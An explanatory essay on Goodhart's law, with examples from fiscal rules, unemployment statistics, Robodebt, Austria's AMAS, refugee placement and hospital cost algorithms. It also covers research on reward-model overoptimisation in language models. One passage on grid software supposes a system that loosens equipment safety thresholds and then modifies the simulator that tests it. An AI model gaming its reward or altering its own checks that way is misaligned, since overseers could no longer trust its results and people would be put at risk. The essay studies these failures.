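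In 1980 the British government set a target of 7% to 11% a year for growth in broad money. Broad money grew by nearly 20%, yet inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. The government had just removed controls on banks, so deposits were growing for reasons that had little to do with spending. An algorithm designed to keep money growth on target would have raised interest rates even further in a deep recession.

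Lucas's objection that people adjust to policy explains one way that such relations stop holding. Suppose the past data come from years when everyone expected inflation of 2%. Unemployment was 5% when inflation matched that expectation, and each extra point of inflation lowered it by half a point, because wages agreed in advance lagged behind prices and made hiring cheaper. An algorithm fitted to these data predicts that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%. It may do so for a year. Then workers come to expect 6% and ask for wages to match, hiring is no longer cheaper, and unemployment returns to 5%. The government has tripled inflation without a lasting fall in unemployment. The prediction stopped holding because the data, though accurate, came from people who expected 2% inflation.

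In Lucas's case the forecast is wrong. Goodhart's law also covers cases where the forecast is right but nobody benefits, such as when the unemployment rate falls as predicted because people have given up looking for work.

### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. They often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

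Regressional Goodhart means selecting on noise. Suppose a ministry pilots 50 wellbeing programmes and expands the one with the largest measured gain in life satisfaction. The true gains differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Each pilot compares 200 participants with 200 other people, which gives the measured gain a standard error of about 0.2. The winner will typically look 0.5 points better than the average programme. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that is real when both the true gains and the errors follow a bell curve:

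expected true advantage = measured advantage × variance of true gains / (variance of true gains + variance of errors)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.1. The ministry will be disappointed, but it has still done better than it would have by choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, says this form of the problem seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can shrink each estimate according to how noisy it is. Shrinking matters most when the pilots differ in size, since the smallest ones tend to produce the most striking results.

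Extremal Goodhart, in which a measure moves outside the range of past data, is harder to foresee. In 2000 American budget surpluses were so large that forecasters expected the federal government to pay off its entire debt by about 2012. Government economists drafted an internal paper, *Life After Debt*, on the problems this would cause. The Federal Reserve bought and sold government bonds to steer interest rates, investors relied on them as a safe asset, and the public pension system had to hold its surplus in them. Reducing debt may have been an improvement at every level of debt in living memory. But an algorithm that minimised debt would have continued to zero, even though no modern data showed how the financial system would work without those bonds.

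*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises causal Goodhart as the case where the measure and the goal move together but changing one does not change the other. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that advanced economies with debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin corrected the calculation in 2013 and found growth of 2.2%, about a point less than in countries with debt between 60% and 90%. Even the smaller gap does not show that cutting debt would speed up growth, because slow growth itself raises the debt ratio. An algorithm that cut debt to raise growth might reduce the debt without raising growth, and the cuts could slow growth further.

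Adversarial Goodhart happens when other people respond to a measure in ways that serve their own aims. Suppose a government pays job agencies €1,000 for each person who leaves the unemployment count. Finding someone a job costs the agency €800, while helping them apply for a disability pension costs €100, so the agency makes a profit of €200 from the job and €900 from the pension. Before the payment existed, people who left the count had usually found work, but the payment weakens that connection.

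### What an objective omits

Even an accurate measure can do harm if the objective leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes and assume that people always want more of each, but a shared resource limit prevents them from having more of everything. The software's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the software keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

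If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the software could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

For example, a government has €10 billion a year to divide between repaying debt (d) and maintaining roads and buildings (m). Each has diminishing returns:

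wellbeing = √d + 2√m

| Debt repayment, € billion | Maintenance, € billion | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

An algorithm that scores only debt repayment starts at the top row of the table and moves down. Repaying the first €2 billion makes people better off, so early evaluations would show a success. The algorithm continues until it spends nothing on maintenance and wellbeing has halved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example about a content recommendation website. People cared equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the outcome eventually got worse whichever two of the four the objective included.

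How much harm this does depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If the law required €6 billion of maintenance, the algorithm would stop at €4 billion of repayment, and wellbeing would be 6.9, still higher than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any given amount under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They also assume that the attributes compete. In the invented economy with a multiplier of 0.9, extra spending lowered both debt and unemployment in the first year, so optimising only one of them did not harm the other that year.

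One proposed remedy is to make the software leave every omitted attribute unchanged. A higher score then always means a better outcome. In the example, maintenance would stay at €10 billion and the government could repay debt only out of new money. This is difficult because somebody has to monitor all the things that nobody thought to include in the objective.

Another proposed remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always contains whatever would currently benefit most from a little more money. In the example, that means debt repayment until €2 billion has been repaid, when the last euro does equal good in either use. Revision reliably improves outcomes if the software wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the reviews. Without the first condition, the safest course in the model is to switch the software off immediately. The second condition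 is hard to meet in public maintenance, because a neglected bridge may take twenty years to become dangerous and annual reviews would find nothing wrong. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but only if both sets of assumptions hold.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the effect of selecting options more and more strictly by a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Suppose a forecasting model scores 10,000 possible budgets whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores all but ten of them correctly. A bug gives those ten a score of 5, whatever their true values.

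| Budgets kept, by score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.50 |
| Best 300 | 0.97 |
| Best 20 | 0.75 |
| Best 10 | 0.50 |

Choosing the budget with the highest score does no better than choosing one at random, even though the correlation between score and true value across all the budgets is about 0.9.

Statisticians describe errors like these as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several kinds of tail, mostly assuming that the error is unrelated to the goal:

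| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving |
| Has a maximum | Exponential (fairly light tail) | The goal improves, then stops improving |
| Has a maximum | Power law (heavy tail) | The goal improves, then falls back to its starting level |

Extra optimisation is therefore useless at worst when the error has a light tail, but it can undo earlier gains when the tail is heavy, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from huge errors. A very high score is still good evidence of a very good policy if a few policies have enormous real benefits and the error has a thinner tail than those benefits.

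For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select. A correlation of 0.9 between measured and true scores is enough to justify keeping about the best half of the options, 0.99 is enough for the best 14%, and keeping only the best 1% requires 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since keeping the best 3% worked very well in the example. But a good correlation can still be very misleading, as in their simulation of a recommendation system. The test underestimated how addictive the content was, and its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true ones. The design that scored highest on the test had a true score of 986, when 56,539 was possible.

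Errors often depend on the goal. Some American hospitals used past health spending as a proxy for patients' needs, but it was misleading for exactly the people who had struggled to get care. If the bug in the budget example affected only the ten worst budgets, strict selection would pick a nearly worthless one. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse a case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and prove that optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. They also find that bell-curve errors remain harmless when they depend on the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. Otherwise the goal could fall, but only if the measure and the goal were negatively correlated from the start, and nobody would knowingly choose such a proxy.

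AI developers often penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty may not help if errors are heavy-tailed, since some policies can then achieve arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original. The scoring models they tested appeared to have light tails. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance when optimising a measure will start to harm the true goal, because that would require a formula for the goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. A ministry setting a budget can't write down the true goal either, but it is slightly better placed because it can check how large the errors were in past forecasts that went badly wrong. However, those records may not include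 the kind of error that matters most.

### Fixed objectives and very capable systems

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable system can pursue it safely. They compare a system that acts at random with one that skilfully pursues a random objective. The first achieves very little, so people keep roughly what they already had. The second rearranges the world to suit its objective, and most possible arrangements are terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome below some threshold between these two results.

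Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D / p

D measures how far the safety threshold is above what a skilled system would achieve with an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other term, p, is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least D/p, or 2.3 million, bits. This number is large because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a long list of alternatives. For software that runs an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might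 contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the objective depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them, and that its designer fixes it in advance. It also assumes that the system knows its environment and finds the best policy for the objective, and that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which ones people value. Finally, it assumes that the system cannot infer the value of one outcome from that of another. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that people value equally, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work. The theorem therefore describes a danger but does not show that actual systems will meet its conditions.

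This result hardly restricts an algorithm that can only move one spending total up or down by 4% of GDP. Almost every permitted outcome is attainable, so p is close to 1 and a few bits are enough. The result would matter more for software that could also rewrite its forecasting model or change how agencies record their data. In the grid example, the software reduces the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds of protective equipment so that the equipment shuts down less often. The software then modifies the simulator that is supposed to test it.

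An imperfect objective can be useful when the system has only a limited ability to optimise it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, as long as the ordinary policies available to the system differ in value, some objective and level of optimisation will do better than acting blindly, however little information the designer can convey. They call this Goldilocks' Law. A system that optimises gently will somewhat more often choose ordinary policies that its objective ranks highly, and will rarely reach the strange outcomes where the objective is badly wrong. The proof does not show how much optimisation is right, or that every flawed objective has a safe level, but it is a reason to keep the 4% limit on spending changes even if a wider range would give a better score.

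### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues had already measured this rise and fall in language models. Companies train these models partly with a reward model, software that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

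Their simplest method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model liked best. The large model's score then followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the damage from going further. The score peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues found the formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a different formula. Larger reward models and more data both gave better results, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

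Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in newer methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. The best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises that square root by only about 40%. The amount of optimisation should therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

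All three sets of experiments used a model in place of human judges, so the curves show how well one model can learn to predict another's output. If public policy behaved similarly, a ministry with 500 times as many survey responses would be justified in optimising its measure only slightly harder.

### Lower debt without a stronger state

Governments have distorted their own measures for much longer, usually without software. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that the EU's deficit rules had led governments to hide deficits in stock-flow adjustments, which the budget balance doesn't include.

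| Case | Change in the measure | What the government gave up or still owed |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1997 | Deficit lower by about 0.5% of GDP | Future pensions of France Télécom's staff |
| Greece, currency swaps from 2001 | Debt understated by 2.3% of GDP in 2009 | The same money, under a different label |
| Poland, 2014 | Debt lower by about 9% of GDP | Pensions that private funds would have paid |
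| Britain, 2017 | Debt lower by £1.7 billion | Student loans with a face value of £3.5 billion |

A government can improve its reported finances by taking on pension obligations, because official debt does not include promises to pay future pensions. France Télécom paid the French government 37.5 billion francs to take over its pension obligations. The payment counted as income in the year that decided which countries could join the euro, and the pensions fell due decades later. Poland took government bonds from private pension funds and cancelled them, while promising to pay the pensions itself. This reduced its official debt by ten times as much as the hypothetical government did by cutting spending by 4% of GDP. A debt-minimising algorithm with access to pension funds would therefore choose such transfers first.

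The British sale was smaller, at less than 0.1% of GDP, but it shows how an accounting rule can make a bad sale look good. The government's main debt measure counted the cash from the sale but not the value of the loans, so a sale at almost any price would have reduced measured debt. Selling may have been sensible if the government expected few repayments, but nobody could tell that from the debt figure.

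Off-balance-sheet deals can also cost more than ordinary borrowing. Under Britain's private finance contracts, companies borrowed to build schools and hospitals, and the state paid them for decades. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in 2018 that about 700 projects had a capital value of around £60 billion, or 3% of GDP. Most of that did not count as public debt. The office estimated that one group of schools cost about 40% more than if the government had borrowed the money itself.

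### Fewer unemployed people without more jobs

David Autor and Mark Duggan estimated in 2003 that three changes had together lowered measured American unemployment by half a percentage point since 1984: easier access to disability benefits, higher payments relative to low wages, and weaker demand for less skilled workers. People who had lost their jobs moved onto disability benefits and stopped looking for work. In the invented economy, creating enough jobs to lower unemployment by that much would take extra spending of 1.7% of GDP.

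In Britain the effect may have been larger. Christina Beatty, Steve Fothergill and Tony Gore of Sheffield Hallam University estimated that in 2017 about 760,000 people on incapacity benefits, equal to more than 2% of the labour force, would have had jobs if the whole country had been at full employment. The estimate assumes that people in former mining towns could be employed at the same rate as similar people in the most prosperous areas. It does not imply that claimants were faking illness. Many had health problems that an employer might have accommodated when workers were scarce.

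Training schemes can have the same effect. In 1996 the Swedish government promised to halve open unemployment from 8% to 4% by 2000. The next year it began an adult education programme with roughly 100,000 full-time places a year, equal to about 2% of the labour force. Full-time students did not count as unemployed. Sweden reached its target, partly because of a strong recovery, and some participants gained useful qualifications. But each unemployed person who enrolled full-time lowered the unemployment rate immediately, whether or not the course later led to a job.

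### Better survey answers without better lives

Survey design can change reported life satisfaction by accident. Angus Deaton found that when Gallup asked Americans about politics just before asking them to rate their lives, the average rating was about 0.6 points lower on the 0 to 10 ladder. Moving the politics question would have raised the average about 60 times as much as the mental health programme described earlier, which raised the national average by 0.01 points.

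Changes in survey wording can also hide decades of improvement. Japan's income per head rose about fivefold between 1958 and 1987, but reported life satisfaction seemed not to rise. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that the government had changed the survey questions several times and that, after accounting for those changes, satisfaction had risen with income. An algorithm trained on the uncorrected data would have treated economic growth as having no effect on wellbeing.

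There is little evidence of governments pressing people to report happier lives, probably because so little money has depended on the answers. Student satisfaction scores, which affect British universities' positions in league tables, show how this could happen. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University telling psychology students to give good ratings, because employers would think less of their degrees if the department did badly. The funding council removed the department from that year's results. Nobody could say how much the pressure had changed the scores, and without the recording they would have looked normal.

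### A flawed target compared with no target

Governments may still do better with a target that distorts behaviour than with no target. In the early 2000s, England told its hospitals to deal with almost all emergency patients within four hours. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found clear signs of distortion that made the measure less informative, with many patients leaving the department just before the limit and doctors admitting more of them to wards. But the affected patients also waited about 20 minutes less, and their death rate fell by 14%.

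Fiscal rules can work despite the accounting tricks. In 2001 Italy relaxed its budget rules for towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just below and just above that size, before and after the change, and found that the towns with relaxed rules ran larger deficits. The rules had evidently restrained some real borrowing. Without a debt target, a finance ministry would respond to other things, such as newspaper headlines, lobbying or last year's budget, which may be worse guides.

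This is a good defence of targets that officials pursue by ordinary means, but a weaker one for software that searches every option. An official who looked at 20 of the 10,000 budgets at random and chose the one with the highest score would have only a 2% chance of seeing a budget affected by the bug, and the chosen budget would be worth 0.94 on average. Software that compared all 10,000 would always choose an affected budget, worth 0.5 on average. The search for Egyptian policy packages ran 1.8 million simulations, so an error in its model that favoured only one package in a million would have had a good chance of turning up.

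## Benefit, health and job-placement algorithms in use

Governments and hospitals already use software to help make decisions about individuals, mostly with far simpler methods than the search through Egyptian policy packages. In the four cases below, the results depended heavily on the choice of what to calculate.

| System | What the software calculated | What its owners wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Gap between reported and averaged income | Repayment of overpaid benefits, and budget savings |
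| AMAS, Austria | Chance of finding work | More jobs from a limited support budget |
| Refugee placement, US and Switzerland | Chance of having a job in each location | Refugees who settle successfully |
| Care programmes, US hospitals | Future health costs | Extra care for the patients who need it most |

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays many benefits every two weeks, based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office records earnings over much longer periods, often a year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to spread those earnings evenly across fortnights and compare the result with what people had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how anyone whose averaged income was higher had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the department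 decided that they owed it money.

Averaging fails when earnings vary. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If they claimed a student allowance in the second half and truthfully reported no income, the averaged figures make it look as if they hid A$1,000 every fortnight.

Deanna Amato, who worked for a café and began full-time study in February 2012, received a debt of this kind. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives the calculation:

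1. Tax records showed earnings of A$24,811 from July 2011 to June 2012.
2. Dividing by 366 days and multiplying by 14 gave A$949.05 a fortnight.
3. An official replaced the income Amato had reported for each fortnight from 21 March to 26 June with A$949.05.
4. The official recalculated her allowance for each fortnight and added up the differences, which came to A$2,924.28. The department then added a penalty of A$291.10.

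Amato knew nothing about this, because the letters went to an old address. The department took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, it asked her employer and her bank what she had earned. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) notes that the department could have done this before raising the debt. It had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others, so overall the government had owed her about A$485.

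Uneven income was normal for people on benefits. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford describes the data he analysed for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into robodebt. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, and the share was no higher than about 10% in any group he examined.

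### A savings target that rewarded mistakes

Robodebt's software applied a fixed rule rather than searching for the best policy. The objective, saving money, was set out in the government's budget. The 2015 package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a later total of A$4.7 billion in expected savings, which is presumably higher because the government expanded the scheme.

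A target for money recovered counts a false debt as a success if the person pays. Suppose the department sends 100 people a bill for A$2,000, only 20 of them owe it, and half of each group pays. The department collects A$100,000, of which A$80,000 was never owed. An objective that counts all money collected gives a score of 100,000. One that adds the money correctly collected and subtracts the rest gives −60,000. Checking payslips before sending the bills would lower the first score and raise the second.

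The actual figures, from the Federal Court and the Royal Commission, were much larger:

| Robodebt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | A$1,763 million |
| Money recovered from about 381,000 of them | A$751 million |
| Savings, as estimated in 2023 | A$406 million |
| Cost of running, suspending and unwinding the scheme | A$971 million |

The prime minister gave the last two figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, and they imply a net loss of A$565 million. Robodebt therefore failed even to save money. A realistic forecast of its costs and errors would have stopped it without any change to the objective.

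The government also had to repay people. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that the first settlement included A$720 million in repayments, A$400 million in cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, after the Royal Commission uncovered new documents. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

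### Faults that a better objective would not have fixed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debts, and found that the scheme had caused widespread trauma.

Much of the Commission's report concerned law and oversight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might conflict with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later, the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why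 the legal advice had apparently changed.

For years, outside checks did not stop the scheme. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department kept using the method. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Morrison. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, when Amato's case was before the court.

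An objective that penalised false debts would have given officials a reason to check payslips. An objective of correct payments would also have credited them for finding the A$486.64 that Amato should have received. But neither objective would have made averaging lawful or prevented officials from misleading the Ombudsman. And even if Parliament had legalised averaging, Amato's debt would still have been wrong.

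Australian officials made a similar legal mistake outside the Robodebt scheme. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes how they spread earnings across two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when someone had earned the money, in cases where the law did not allow this.

### Money owed to the state and money owed by it

Robodebt also shows how easy it is to confuse two meanings of "debt". The debt ratio measures what a government owes its lenders. It leaves out what benefit claimants owe the government, which is a government asset. Sending out A$1.76 billion in demands therefore did not change the ratio. Collecting the money could lower it, but only if the government used that money to borrow less.

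The effect would have been very small in any case. Australia's annual GDP was then roughly A$2 trillion, so the A$751 million recovered over four years came to about 0.04% of one year's GDP. Even savings of A$4.7 billion would have been less than 0.25%. According to the Royal Commission, Morrison had publicly linked his department's work to the government's aim of balancing the budget. In the end, the refunds, compensation and running costs increased government borrowing.

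A finance ministry that wants a lower debt ratio has good reason to examine large taxes and spending programmes. But a benefits agency's task is to pay people the right amount, so a programme that reviews past payments should be judged by how often it gets that amount right.

### Austria: help the likeliest or the worst placed?

Around 2015, unemployment in Austria was rising faster than the budget for training and other support, according to Bachberger-Strolz in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, and people were debating how to target the money better. In response, the public employment service, the AMS, developed AMAS, a model that used records of earlier jobseekers to estimate a new jobseeker's chance of finding work.

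AMAS sorted people into three groups, using thresholds that Doris Allhutter and other researchers described in 2020. The high-prospects group had more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. The low-prospects group had less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else was in the middle group.

The inputs included age, gender, education, health, past employment and the local job market. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that the model counted care duties only for women. In a version the developers published in 2018, being a woman lowered the underlying score by 0.14, and having care duties lowered it by a further 0.15. If the model gave a man a 50% chance of finding work, it would have given a woman with the same record about 46%, or 43% if she had care duties.

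These deductions may have accurately described whom employers hired, but whether they harmed women depended on how the AMS used the scores. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses a similar prediction to contact the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment first, so a lower score there brings earlier help. The AMS planned to spend most on people with medium prospects, so a lower score could bring a woman more support if it moved her out of the top group, or less if it moved her into the bottom one.

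An invented example shows what the AMS hoped to gain:

| Prospects | Chance of work without support | Chance with support | Extra jobs per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 83% | 3 |
| Medium | 45% | 60% | 15 |
| Low | 15% | 25% | 10 |

If the aim is as many jobs as possible, the medium group should get the places. If a job for someone in the low group counts more than 1.5 times as much as one for someone in the medium group, the low group should get them. A government might give those jobs that much weight because people in the low group would otherwise spend years out of work, or because they are already the worst off.

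The disagreement is partly about facts, though. AMAS estimated people's prospects (the second column of the table), but the decision depends on how much support improves them (the last column), and people with middling prospects do not necessarily gain the most. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes in 2018 and found larger effects for women and for people who had been unemployed for a long time. If support raised the low group's chance of work from 15% to 32%, giving them the places would both produce the most jobs and help the people with the worst prospects, so the AMS would have had no reason to favour the medium group under either objective.

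Austrian law gives the AMS, the public employment service, two duties. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's High Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the AMS must match people with jobs efficiently and economically, and it must also make sure that groups at particular risk of unemployment are offered suitable support. Parliament did not rank these duties or give them the weights that would turn them into an objective function.

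According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), the AMS tested the system briefly in autumn 2018 and planned to make advisers use it from January 2021. Allhutter and Mager (2021) recount in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* that civil rights groups protested. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, mainly because no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling.

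The legal dispute lasted five years. A federal court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the High Administrative Court set that decision aside three years later. In September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the judges found no breach of EU data protection law, because advisers could override the score and made the final decision.

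The AMS won the case too late to save the system. It had deleted the data and the model in 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and its head told The International (*AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*) that it would not revive them. The judges ruled on data protection and on who makes the final decision. They left politicians to decide whether Austria should spend more on people with medium or low prospects.

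### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

When a country accepts refugees, officials often decide which region or city they will live in. Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed in *Science* in 2018 that an algorithm could improve these choices. It uses records of earlier arrivals to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location. It then combines the predictions for members of the same family, who have to stay together, and searches for the set of placements with the highest expected employment, given the number of places in each location.

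Suppose two families are waiting and two cities have one place each. Family A has a 50% chance of finding work in the first city and 40% in the second. Family B has a 45% chance in the first and 15% in the second. Sending Family A to the second city and Family B to the first gives the higher combined chance of finding work, because their chances add up to 85%, compared with 65% the other way round. However, this gain requires lowering Family A's chance from 50% to 40%.

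Bansak and co-authors tested the method on past arrivals in two countries:

| Country | When employment was measured | Actual placements | Projected with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 days after arrival | 34% | 48% |
| Switzerland | Third year after arrival | 15% | 26% |

These relative gains of about 40% and 70% are projections. Nobody moved the refugees in the study, so the researchers had to predict how each would have done elsewhere. When an algorithm picks the best of many predictions, some of its choices look good only because of errors, as with the ministry that expanded its best-looking pilot. A city where ten Somali drivers found work quickly might also have no jobs left for the next fifty.

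Narges Ahani and co-authors built a similar tool, Annie Moore, which an American resettlement agency has used to suggest placements. They also tested it on past data, and projected employment gains of 22% to 38%. In 2018 the Swiss migration authority announced a pilot in which the algorithm would place some asylum seekers and the usual procedure would place others. Comparing the two groups' employment over several years gives better evidence than tests on past data, because researchers don't have to guess what would have happened to each person elsewhere.

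Even a successful trial would not show that early employment is the right target. An engineer who takes a warehouse job in the second month counts as a success at 90 days, while one who spends the first year learning English and requalifying counts as a failure. The measure also leaves out wages, children's schooling, mental health and whether the family has relatives nearby. The Swiss measure, taken in the third year, allows more time for retraining but still leaves out these other factors.

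The 90-day measure fits American resettlement programmes, which aim to make refugees self-supporting quickly and record employment at that point. Designers tend to choose a target that someone already records. If an agency tracked income and health after five years, it could train the same software on those outcomes, but it would have to wait longer for the data, which might then reflect an outdated job market.

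Avidit Acharya, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller later proposed letting refugees rank the locations. The algorithm would follow their rankings as far as possible while keeping expected average employment above a minimum, so employment would be a constraint instead of the objective. This seems a clear improvement where refugees know something about the places on offer, because they can consider relatives, climate or a particular school that no database records.

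### Health costs as a measure of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses, appointments and help with medication. Places are limited, so many hospitals use software to find the patients most likely to need them. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors examined one widely used product, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large hospital. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the 3% with the highest predicted costs were automatically considered for the programme.

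The software gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients because it used cost as a stand-in for need. Cost is a plausible stand-in, since sick people usually use more care. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care and less reason to trust the health system. Among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

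The researchers could find this because they had both the scores and the medical records. Outsiders studying commercial software seldom have both. The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
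|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. (A more widely quoted change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill.)

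The fault was in the objective, not the predictions. The original software predicted costs about equally well for both groups and did not use race. If it had wrongly expected Black patients to cost less than they did, better data could have corrected the error. But even perfect predictions of cost would have ranked a sick person who gets little care below an equally sick person who gets a lot. In the table, the cost model was the best of the three at finding expensive patients and the worst at finding ill ones.

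Even for a hospital that runs the programme only to save money, avoidable costs would be a better target than the original one, total costs, because extra nursing can prevent an emergency visit but not a planned operation. Targeting avoidable costs would also have raised the share of Black patients by half.

Obermeyer and co-authors contacted the software's manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they changed the algorithm's target from cost to a combination of health and cost, without adding inputs or improving the learning method. This reduced the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score by 84%.

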